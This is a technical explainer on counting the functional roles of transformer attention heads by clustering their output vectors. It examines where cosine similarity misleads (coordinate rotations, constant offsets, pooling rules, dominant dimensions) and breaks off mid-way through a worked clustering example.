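# Counting the functional roles of attention heads by clustering their outputs, and what cosine similarity can and cannot show

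## What an attention head does, and what it means for two heads to share a role

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. A transformer consists of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token to another. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use in experiments, has 144 attention heads.

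Nobody assigns the heads their jobs. Training sets the numbers inside them, and interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have to find out afterwards what each head does. The 144 heads might do 144 different things, or only 12, with 12 heads doing each. One quick way to estimate the number of jobs is to record the vector each head outputs, measure how closely the vectors of different heads match in direction, group the heads with similar outputs and count the groups. Whether this count is a number of roles depends on what a head computes and on what "role" means.

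### Inside one layer

At every token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each component of the model then reads from it and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components.

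The default GPT-2 settings that Hugging Face publishes are 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a model width of 768. Each head works in an equal share of that width, 768 ÷ 12 = 64 dimensions. It has four matrices of its own. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each turn the 768 numbers of the stream into 64. Write $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$. A head working at position $i$ computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from its own position, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from every position up to and including its own. Then:

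$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The dot product of query and key gives each position a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When people say a head "attends to" a token, they mean the token's weight is large.

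The raw head output $r_i$ is the weighted sum of the values, a vector of 64 numbers. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps it to the written output $h_i$, a vector of 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream. An analyst comparing heads has to pick one of these two vectors. The choice matters because each head's raw output has its own set of 64 coordinates, whereas all 144 written outputs share the same 768.

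Programmers usually implement a layer differently: they lay the twelve raw outputs end to end and multiply the resulting 768 numbers by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same calculation. Cut the big matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum of twelve separate written outputs. So the attention layer does nothing beyond

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

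and it makes sense to lift out one head's contribution and look at it alone. (In the real model a normalisation step rescales the stream before the heads read it, and a second kind of component, the MLP, adds its own output after the attention layer.)

The four matrices act only in pairs. Attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, so they depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$. This product is the QK map, and it determines where the head attends. The values pass through $W_V$ and then $W_O$, so a head that attends fully to position $j$ writes $W_O W_V x_j$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV map. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two maps are completely separable. Two heads can attend to the same positions and write different things, or copy in the same way from different positions, so any account of what a head does needs to cover both maps.

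Each map is a 768 × 768 matrix, but it passes through a 64-dimensional bottleneck, so a head can write only into a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. The twelve heads in one layer could in principle write into entirely separate subspaces, since 12 × 64 = 768. But all 144 heads together have 9,216 output dimensions and only 768 to write into, so some overlap between the outputs of heads in different layers is unavoidable, whatever the heads are doing.

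### Redundancy and role

People mix up redundancy and functional role when they discuss how many heads a model "really" has. A head is redundant to the extent that an engineer could remove or replace it because other parts of the model supply the same thing. A head's functional role is the operation it performs on its inputs, together with how the rest of the model uses the result.

Whether two heads share a role is a different question from whether either is redundant. Suppose two heads both copy a name to the output, and each supplies half of the contribution needed to produce the right answer. They share a role, but neither is redundant, because removing either one lowers accuracy. Now suppose only one head in a model tracks the indentation of computer code. Its role is unique, but removing it would not lower accuracy on a test of French translation. Redundancy depends on the rest of the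 model and on the test, while a role depends on the head and the components that read from it.

A head's role can also depend somewhat on the inputs and on the rule used to assign it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles from heads' attention statistics on the inputs under study rather than from earlier papers' labels, on the grounds that roles depend on the input distribution. A small change to its sorting rule, using a different target position for one of the statistics, changed the labels of 13.1% of heads.

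### Removing and replacing outputs

Researchers can find out what a head contributes by ablating it, which means removing its output and seeing what the model loses. The crude version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation therefore replaces the output with its average over a set of texts, which removes what varies between texts and keeps what is constant. For example, if a head always outputs a name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name.

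Patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves one head's output, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head carried information about the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, teaches the method with a similar example.

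The direction of the swap determines what it tests. The clean prompt is the one on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Patching a clean output into a corrupted run tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted output into a clean run tests whether the original output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that works as long as either A or B feeds it. Corrupting only one of the two leaves C working, so a researcher who removes one head at a time will list both as dispensable, though removing the pair would break the model.

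Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the components that handle the leader's identity. It misses any component that represents, in the same way for both prompts, that the answer should be a country. The results hold for the chosen prompts but may not generalize to others.

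### How many heads could go

Researchers began asking how many different roles attention heads play after a surprising result in 2019, when two groups removed heads from trained models and found that most of them hardly seemed to matter.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took an English–French translation model and zeroed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads of its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. They concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because if two heads can cover for each other, removing either one alone may have little effect even when the model needs one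 of them. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT, a language model from Google, about 40% before quality visibly suffered, after which it fell sharply. Some layers worked nearly as well with a single head, but cutting the last encoder–decoder layer to one lowered the score by at least 13.5 BLEU. Michel's later summary (2020), *Are sixteen heads really better than one?*, put the removable share at up to 60%, depending on the task and the model.

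Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed many more heads in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for every open gate, and continued training to close as many gates as possible. An English–Russian model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of its full score with 38 of its 48 encoder heads removed. On film subtitles, an easier task, the loss was 0.25 BLEU with only 4 of the 48 heads left.

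They also found that the important heads did three kinds of job: attending to the neighbouring token, attending to a word in a particular grammatical relation (a verb's subject, say), and attending to the rarest word in the sentence. Heads with these jobs were the last to be removed, and a version of the model with 17 heads still had every one of the jobs. The number of surviving heads is not a reliable count of roles, because Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while removing heads, which Michel and colleagues did not. Some jobs moved to the surviving heads during this training, and a few of those heads ended up with more than one. The 4 or 10 heads left at the end measure how far training can compress the encoder, and the original model may have divided the work quite differently.

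The two numbers roughly match in an idealised setting. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of attention whose data contain a known number of hidden features. In that model, about one head per feature must be kept and the rest can be removed. In real language, the number of features is unknown. Published labels for heads are little help in counting roles. The taxonomy in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists about forty named types, including "mover", "name mover" and "letter mover" heads. Different researchers named these three while studying different tasks.

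### A circuit with known roles

We can check a counting method against heads whose roles have already been worked out by other means. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

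One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that do this by working backwards from the output, mainly using path patching. In this form of patching, the replaced output reaches only chosen later components, which separates a head's direct effect on them from effects that travel through other heads. They found three heads in the late layers that pushed the output directly towards the right name. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". They then tested the OV map alone by feeding it the stream at a name's position and checking whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. It did in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. Having found the three heads' causal effect and described their operation, Wang and colleagues moved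 one step back, to the heads that affect where these three attend.

It ended with 26 heads in seven classes. The labels give layer and head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
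| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write against them |
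| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name if the name movers are knocked out |

The known answer is therefore seven, though that count is less certain than it looks in the table. The circuit keeps 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" when every head outside it is mean-ablated. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is still missing some of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues chose the eight members of the backup class by an admittedly arbitrary cut-off, and only four of them closely resemble the name movers.

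The duplicate token and induction heads are harder to classify. They attend to different tokens by different mechanisms, but Wang and colleagues describe them as performing the same role because the S-inhibition heads use both for the same purpose. If we count by use alone, the circuit has six classes or fewer. Outside this task, induction heads continue repeated patterns. Having seen A followed by B, they predict B the next time A appears. Here their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John". A definition of role therefore has to include the operation as well as the use, and even a careful human count depends on how much weight each gets.

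### The counting method

Working out what those 26 heads do took a long series of experiments on one task in one small model. Clustering outputs is attractive because it avoids those experiments. The method has five steps.

1. Record. Run the model on a collection of inputs and save every head's output, often as an average. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments, averaged over 3,000 of these "jets".
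2. Compare. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of heads, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the 448 heads of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, *HydraHead* (2026) has a table of 448 × 448 such values.
3. Cluster. Merge the most similar heads into groups, then the most similar groups into larger ones. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does this by average distance between members, although it compares where heads attend and not what they output.
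4. Cut. Choose a threshold at which merging stops. In that same study it is a distance of 0.50.
5. Count the groups that remain, and take their number as the number of roles.

In the jet classifier, three heads in one layer had pairwise similarities between 0.81 and 0.95, two heads in an earlier layer reached 0.92, and a late head stayed below 0.48 with every other head in the circuit. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* treats the three heads in one layer as consistent with redundant roles and the late head as consistent with a distinct operation. It then tests the redundancy by ablating heads in pairs, which a cluster count alone does not do.

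## Turning head outputs into vectors and comparing them by cosine similarity

Similarities such as the 0.95 between two heads of the jet classifier look like plain measurements. But an analyst has to make several decisions before a computer can produce one, and other decisions would give another number for the same two heads. The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

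$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The cosine formula takes one vector from each head, but a head produces a vector at every token of every text, and each vector has a raw and a written version. The analyst has to pick a version, decide whether to subtract each head's average output, and reduce thousands of vectors per head to one number per pair of heads. Cosine similarity also ignores the vectors' lengths.

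### Raw outputs have no shared coordinates

Take one head and any rotation $R$ of its 64-dimensional space, which is a matrix with $R^T R = I$. Replace the head's value matrix $W_V$ with $R W_V$ and its output matrix $W_O$ with $W_O R^T$. The attention weights stay the same, because they depend only on queries and keys, while every value vector $v_j$ becomes $R v_j$. The new raw and written outputs are

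$$r_i' = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} R v_j = R r_i, \qquad h_i' = W_O R^T R \, r_i = W_O r_i = h_i$$

The rotation changes the head's raw output but not the vector it adds to the residual stream, so the model's predictions stay the same. In a two-dimensional toy case, if two heads both have the raw output (1, 0), their cosine similarity is 1. Rotating the second head's coordinates by 90 degrees changes the cosine to 0, and rotating them by 180 degrees instead changes it to −1. An analyst can therefore get any cosine from −1 to 1 without changing what the model does.

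*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, can replace $R$ if its inverse goes into the output matrix. It follows that only the product of the value and output matrices (the OV map) can be identified from what the attention layer does. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that, apart from a negligible set of weights, two attention layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and by such changes of coordinates within each head, for queries and keys as well as for values and outputs. All these versions make the same predictions, so training to reduce prediction error does not push two heads toward matching coordinates.

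An experiment by Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows how badly an analysis can go wrong when it depends on arbitrary coordinates. Kim multiplied a head's query matrix by a constant and divided its key matrix by the same constant. This doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it changes the gradients of the two matrices, which some engineers use to rank heads for removal. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the sets of 22 heads chosen for removal before and after the change differed in four heads. One of the pruned models classified 94.84% of reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing. This rescaling doesn't affect cosine similarity, because multiplying a vector by a positive constant doesn't change its direction, but rotation can. Kim also points out that compression tools routinely rewrite a model's weights in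 ways that preserve its function. Two copies of a model that behave identically may therefore give different raw head outputs.

Written outputs do not have this problem, because all heads add them to the same stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. This rotation multiplies every head's written output by the same matrix $Q$, and the cosines between outputs do not change because $(Qh_1) \cdot (Qh_2) = h_1 \cdot h_2$.

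Instead of the heads' outputs, an analyst could compare the subspaces spanned by their weight matrices, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does. Rotating a head's internal coordinates does not change the set of vectors that its output matrix can produce. The drawback is that this set includes every vector the head could produce, not just those it produces on real text.

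### The same heads before and after rotation

Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, measured how much the choice of coordinates matters in a real model. They wanted to save memory in Meta's language model LLaMA2-7B by merging heads so that several could share one set of keys and values. They ran the model on 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each and saved every head's value vectors. For each pair of heads in a layer, they computed the cosine similarity between their value vectors at every token and took the average. The vast majority of pairs were almost orthogonal, so the heads appeared to have hardly anything in common.

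They then rotated one head of each pair to match the other as closely as possible. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Suppose the columns of $X$ are the value vectors of one head, scaled to length 1, and the columns of $Y$ are those of the other. If the singular value decomposition of $Y X^T$ is $U \Sigma Z^T$, the best rotation (reflections allowed) is $Q = U Z^T$. The average cosine similarity after the rotation is the sum of the singular values in $\Sigma$ divided by the number of tokens. Jin and colleagues built each rotation into the head's value matrix and its inverse into the output matrix, which left the model's outputs unchanged. The similarities rose sharply.

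The rotations also made the heads easier to merge. Merging reduced each layer's 32 sets of keys and values to 4. The model then averaged 77.0% on eight question-answering tasks when the heads were merged without rotation, and 81.5% when neighbouring heads were first rotated into alignment. So at least some of the near-zero cosines came from mismatched coordinates, and the heads were more similar than those cosines indicated.

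The higher similarities also call for caution. The procedure picks the rotation that gives the highest average, so the average cannot go down. Jin and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 but did not subtract each head's average. If the values of both heads contain a large constant part, a rotation can line up the constant parts and raise the cosine at every token, even if the heads otherwise vary independently. The cosine after alignment also measures only whether two heads carry the same information in some coordinate system, not whether they write it into the same directions of the stream, where the same later components could read it.

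### Heads that share a value matrix

Many recent models share value matrices between heads from the start. In grouped-query attention, which *HydraHead* describes as the predominant choice in modern language models, each head has its own query matrix, but all heads in a group use the same keys and values. As Kim notes, such a group has only one change of coordinates to choose and not one per head. Rotating the shared value matrix turns the raw outputs of the whole group together, so the cosines within the group survive. (They do not survive a change that stretches some directions more than others.)

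Raw outputs are still not good enough in these models. If two heads in one group attend fully to the same token, their raw outputs are both that token's value vector, so their cosine is 1. But each head has its own block of the output matrix, so the two may write quite different vectors to the stream. Raw cosines between heads in different groups are still meaningless because the coordinates are arbitrary. A table of raw cosines for such a model therefore mixes meaningful and meaningless entries, and a clustering program will treat them all the same way.

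### Pooling over tokens

Suppose the analyst has chosen to compare written outputs, and two heads write vectors $h_1[n]$ and $h_2[n]$ at each of $N$ tokens. There are three common ways to reduce these vectors to a single number. The right-hand column of the table shows the results for a made-up case with ten tokens. On nine of them, one head writes (1, 0) and the other writes (0, 1). On the tenth, both write (10, 0).

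| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the mean outputs | $\cos\left(\bar h_1, \bar h_2\right)$ | 0.74 |
| Mean of the cosines at each token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \cos\left(h_1[n], h_2[n]\right)$ | 0.10 |
| Cosine of the flattened outputs (all tokens end to end in one long vector) | $\frac{\sum_n h_1[n] \cdot h_2[n]}{\sqrt{\sum_n \|h_1[n]\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n \|h_2[n]\|^2}}$ | 0.92 |

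At a threshold of 0.8, these two heads would count as one role under the last rule and as two under the others. The mean of the cosines weights every token equally, so the nine tokens on which the heads disagree keep it below the threshold. Flattening gives more weight to tokens where the heads' output vectors are longer, so the tenth token outweighs the other nine.

All three rules are in use in some form. Jin and colleagues average the cosines at each token. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) combines two of the rules, though it compares attention patterns rather than outputs. It flattens each head's attention matrix for one prompt, takes the cosine, and then averages over prompts. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the cosine of mean outputs, which is the riskiest of the three because averaging discards everything that varies from input to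 input. Two heads can have parallel averages even if their outputs vary from jet to jet in unrelated ways, or perpendicular averages even if their outputs vary identically. The cosine of 0.95 between two heads of the jet classifier therefore shows that their average outputs are nearly parallel, but not whether they respond alike to any particular jet.

Pooling also involves choosing which token positions to include. The name mover heads of GPT-2 small act at the last word of the sentence about Mary and John, which is one token out of fourteen, so an average over all the tokens mostly reflects what the heads do elsewhere. At the first position, a head can attend only to that position, so its output there is the same whatever its QK map is. The model's vectors at the first position are also nearly identical across texts. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a mean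 cosine above 0.99 between the vectors for any two tokens at the first position, against 0.623 for tokens at other positions. These are vectors of the whole model, which heads take as input, rather than outputs of single heads. An analyst who runs thousands of short texts and keeps the first token of each will add many nearly identical vectors to the sample.

### Constant parts and centring

A cosine of 0.623 is high for vectors of 768 numbers, because random directions in a space that large have cosines close to zero. Cosines this high usually occur because all the vectors contain the same constant part. The effect of that part is easy to calculate for two heads.

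Let the heads write $h_1 = c + x_1$ and $h_2 = c + x_2$. The vector $c$ has length $a$ and is the same at every token, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ have length 1, average to zero, and vary independently of each other. In the dot product $h_1 \cdot h_2$, every term except $c \cdot c = a^2$ averages to zero. The squared length of each output averages $a^2 + 1$. So the flattened cosine is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + 1}$$

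The flattened cosine is 0.5 for $a = 1$, 0.8 for $a = 2$ and 0.9 for $a = 3$. The cosine of the mean outputs is 1 for every $a$. Yet the heads never respond to the text in the same way. Subtracting each head's average output before comparing, called centring, removes $c$ and reduces the flattened cosine to 0.

Constant parts can also make similar heads look different. If two heads have constant parts of length 2 that point in opposite directions and identical varying parts of length 1, their flattened cosine is (1 − 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = −0.6 before centring and 1 after it. Centring changes every result computed from the similarities, including counts that need no threshold, such as the effective rank. Centring cannot be used with the cosine of mean outputs, because it makes both means zero.

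Constant parts come from at least two places in a real model. One is the value bias $b$, a fixed vector that many models add to every value. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so the bias contributes the same $W_O b$ to the head's output whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, moves the value biases of all the heads into one constant for the whole layer by default. The documentation of its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module notes that it makes no difference to the model which head such a constant belongs to. The model's predictions stay the same, but the recorded head outputs lose their bias, which changes their uncentred cosines. Two analysts with the same model, texts and formula can therefore get different similarities if one of them switched off this default, but they get the same similarities if they centre the outputs.

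TransformerLens also has an experimental option, off by default, that rewrites each head's value and output matrices so that the output matrix rotates vectors without stretching them. This changes cosines between raw outputs but not between centred written outputs, because the OV map stays the same.

The other source is the residual stream. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the stream separately for each item in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, the centre of these averages moves from a distance of 35 from the origin in the early layers to 379 at the end. The distance from the centre to a typical item's average is about 0.8 times the distance from the origin to the centre, and 0.3 times in the last layer. With these ratios ($a$ = 1.25 and $a$ = 3.3), the formula above gives a cosine of about 0.61 for two items with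 nothing in common beyond the shared centre, rising to 0.92 in the last layer. The measured 0.623 is close to the lower figure. Each head computes its values from this stream, so the constant part of the stream passes into the head's output unless the value matrix removes it.

Centring is still a choice, and it can discard useful information. It removes whatever is constant over the sample, which the analyst chooses. If every prompt in the sample calls for a name, centring a name mover's output removes the information that the answer is a name, which mean ablation would keep. On a broad collection of texts, that information varies, so centring doesn't remove it. Two heads that both write "a name comes next" may therefore look similar on the broad collection and unrelated on the narrow one.

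In a study of a different question, centring made some comparisons worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) took a language model's vectors for 169 demographic groups and checked whether the distances between them matched survey data. The vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.90 in one middle layer. Subtracting the shared part raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 over all pairs of groups. But when the comparison stayed within one type of group, such as combinations of age and political party, centring lowered the correlation for all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The shared part evidently held some information relevant to the comparison. For head outputs, computing the similarities both with and without centring takes little extra computation, and if a pair's cosine drops from 0.8 to 0 after centring, the two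 heads share little beyond a constant.

### Dominant coordinates and lost length

Centring removes a constant, but it does not help if a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Suppose two heads write the same number into one coordinate of the stream, +50 at half the tokens and −50 at the other half, and unrelated numbers of about size 1 into the remaining 767. The large coordinate averages zero, so centring does not change it. The flattened cosine is about 2,500 ÷ (2,500 + 767) = 0.77, and all of it comes from that one coordinate.

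Language models do have coordinates like this, which *All Bark and No Bite* calls rogue dimensions. They respond strongly to the first position and to full stops. Similarity measures mostly reflect what these few coordinates encode, so two heads that both react to full stops might look alike even if they treat other words differently.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested whether cosine similarity works better after the dominant directions are removed from models that turn a text into a single vector. In the nine models whose vectors crowd into a few directions, removing one direction raised the cosine's score, a rank correlation, from 0.324 to 0.364, and cut the lead of the best alternative measure by 38%. Removing the same number of other directions did not have this effect. The gain is modest, and the paper does not claim that it proves the cause,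 because removing a direction also removes anything else the model stores there. In models with well-spread vectors, the top directions held useful information. An analyst of heads faces the same trade-off, because the large coordinate might be an artefact or might be the one thing the two heads are there to write.

The cosine also discards length. If one head writes a vector a hundred times as long as another head's, in the same direction, their cosine is 1. That may be what the analyst wants, since the two might perform the same operation with different force, but the short one could disappear without the model noticing. The averaging rule makes the loss worse, because a token at which a head writes almost nothing counts as much as one at which it writes a great deal. (Some heads have near-zero output most of the time.)

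Using plain dot products keeps the vectors' lengths in the comparison. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) took each BERT head and computed the dot product between that head's raw outputs for every pair of 128 tokens, producing a 128 × 128 table. The tables differed visibly between heads. In the last layer, most heads linked tokens a short distance apart, while one linked repeated tokens across the whole text.

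Rotating a head's coordinates does not change such a table, because both vectors in each dot product come from the same head and the rotation cancels out: $(R r_i) \cdot (R r_j) = r_i \cdot r_j$. Halevi and colleagues did not need this property, but it would let an analyst compare two heads through their tables without the coordinate problem, even with raw outputs. Like alignment by rotation, this would compare which tokens each head treats as similar and ignore where in the stream it writes. However, dot products have no upper limit, and tokens with long outputs outweigh the others.

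### A penalty on similar outputs

To make the heads of a translation model differ more from each other, Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, tried three additions to the training objective. These rewarded low cosine similarity between the heads' value vectors, low overlap between the positions the heads attend to, and low cosine similarity between the heads' raw outputs. The addition based on raw outputs worked best, raising the Chinese–English score from 24.13 to 24.78 BLEU when applied to the encoder. Combining the additions brought no further gain.

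To see what had happened to the heads, they computed a disagreement score. For $H$ heads with outputs $O^1, \ldots, O^H$, their formula is

$$D = -\frac{1}{H^2} \sum_{i,\,j} \cos\left(O^i, O^j\right)$$

and they report $e^D$, which is at most 1. Without any addition to training, the score for outputs was 0.881. With the reward for different outputs it was 0.997, and they concluded that the output vectors had become "almost perpendicular to each other".

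The printed formula leads to a different conclusion, because $i$ and $j$ each run over all the heads, so the sum includes the similarity of each head to itself, which is always 1. With 8 heads there are 64 terms, and 8 of them are these fixed ones. If $m$ is the mean cosine over the other 56, then $D = -(8 + 56m)/64$, and a reported score $s$ implies

$$m = -\frac{1 + 8 \ln s}{7}$$

Exactly perpendicular heads have $m = 0$ and a score of $e^{-1/8} = 0.8825$, almost the same as the ordinary model's score. The table converts the scores that Li and colleagues report into mean cosines between different heads.

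| Addition to training | Value vectors: score | Value vectors: mean cosine | Outputs: score | Outputs: mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.001 | 0.881 | 0.002 |
| Different value vectors | 0.999 | −0.142 | 0.935 | −0.066 |
| Different positions | 0.882 | 0.001 | 0.882 | 0.001 |
| Different outputs | 0.989 | −0.130 | 0.997 | −0.139 |

So the heads' output vectors were perpendicular on average before any training to make them differ. Training then lowered their mean cosine to about −0.139, close to the lowest possible value for eight vectors. If $m$ is the mean cosine between pairs, the sum of eight vectors of length 1 has a squared length of $8 + 56m$. This cannot be negative, so $m$ cannot fall below −1/7, or about −0.143.

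This recalculation assumes that the scores follow the printed formula and that the model had eight heads, like the smaller of the paper's two models. If the program left out the self-similarities, 0.997 would indeed mean almost perpendicular vectors. But then the score would exceed 1 whenever the average cosine was negative, and Li and colleagues give 1 as its maximum. It would also be a coincidence that all four scores unaffected by a reward for low cosines lie within 0.002 of 0.8825. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* also includes self-similarities in its printed formula for how common a head is within its layer, which averages over all the heads in the layer.

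A mean cosine near the minimum is an odd kind of diversity, because it requires the eight vectors, scaled to length 1, to cancel almost completely. The squared length of their sum is about 0.19, compared with 8 for perpendicular vectors. The direction of any one head's output at a token can therefore be roughly predicted from the other seven, since it is the opposite of their sum. Perpendicular vectors would not allow this prediction. If the aim is for every head to contribute something that the others do not, the ordinary model was closer to it by this measure.

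The score of 0.007 that Li and colleagues report for attended positions in the ordinary model also does not support their conclusion that almost all heads attend to the same positions, because the score depends on sentence length. Their overlap between two heads is a sum over all cells of the attention matrices. An average per token could not exceed 1, so the score could not fall below $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The sum must therefore run over the whole sentence and grow with its length. A score of 0.007 corresponds to a total overlap of about 5, which would be complete agreement in a sentence of five tokens but only slight agreement in a sentence of fifty.

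Given the rotation argument, we would expect the heads' outputs to start out perpendicular. Li and colleagues compared raw outputs, which are perpendicular on average when heads use unrelated coordinates, whether or not the heads do similar work. Jin and colleagues found much the same for the value vectors of LLaMA2-7B. For the same reason, training could have earned part of the reward by rotating one head's value coordinates away from another's and reversing the rotation in the output matrix, which would not affect any translation. The translations improved, so something else in the model also changed, but we cannot tell from the cosines between raw outputs whether the heads came to do more varied work.

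## How clustering turns similarities into a number of groups

Comparing the centred written outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gives a cosine for each of 10,296 pairs. To count roles from these cosines, an analyst has to sort the heads into groups. A computer does the sorting, but the analyst must choose a rule for measuring how similar two groups are and a point at which to stop, and both choices affect the count.

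### Merging heads into a tree

Agglomerative clustering starts with each head in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until, after 143 merges, all 144 heads are in one group.

The similarity of two single heads is just their cosine. For larger groups, the analyst has to choose a linkage, which is a rule for turning many cosines into one. Three linkages are common:

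$$s_{\text{single}}(G, H) = \max_{g \in G,\ h \in H} \cos(g, h)$$

$$s_{\text{average}}(G, H) = \frac{1}{n_G n_H} \sum_{g \in G} \sum_{h \in H} \cos(g, h)$$

$$s_{\text{complete}}(G, H) = \min_{g \in G,\ h \in H} \cos(g, h)$$

Here $n_G$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of heads in the two groups. All three rules compare the groups using pairs with one head from each. Single linkage uses the similarity of the most similar pair, complete linkage uses that of the least similar pair, and average linkage uses the mean similarity over all the pairs.

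After each merge, the program needs the new group's similarity to every other group. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, show how to compute it from the old similarities. If $G$ and $H$ merge, their joint similarity to a third group $K$ is the larger of $s(G, K)$ and $s(H, K)$ under single linkage and the smaller under complete linkage. Under average linkage it is

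$$\frac{n_G \, s(G, K) + n_H \, s(H, K)}{n_G + n_H}$$

The program never goes back to the heads' vectors, so clustering cannot recover anything the cosines left out, such as the length of the outputs or the tokens on which two heads agree. It also never undoes a merge, so a head that joins a group early stays there even if a later group would have suited it better. Murtagh and Contreras call such algorithms greedy.

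The merges form a tree, with each merge drawn at the similarity at which it happened. Every number of groups from 144 down to 1 occurs in this tree. To get a single number, the analyst cuts the tree at a threshold, which keeps the merges at or above that similarity and discards the rest. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) stresses that the algorithms need an external criterion of this kind to produce a partition. In Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Hierarchical agglomerative clustering*, one tree of 30 news stories gives 24 groups when cut at 0.4 and 12 when cut at 0.1.

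### A worked example with six heads

Suppose six heads, A to F, have these cosines:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | | | | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| E | | | | | 0.55 |

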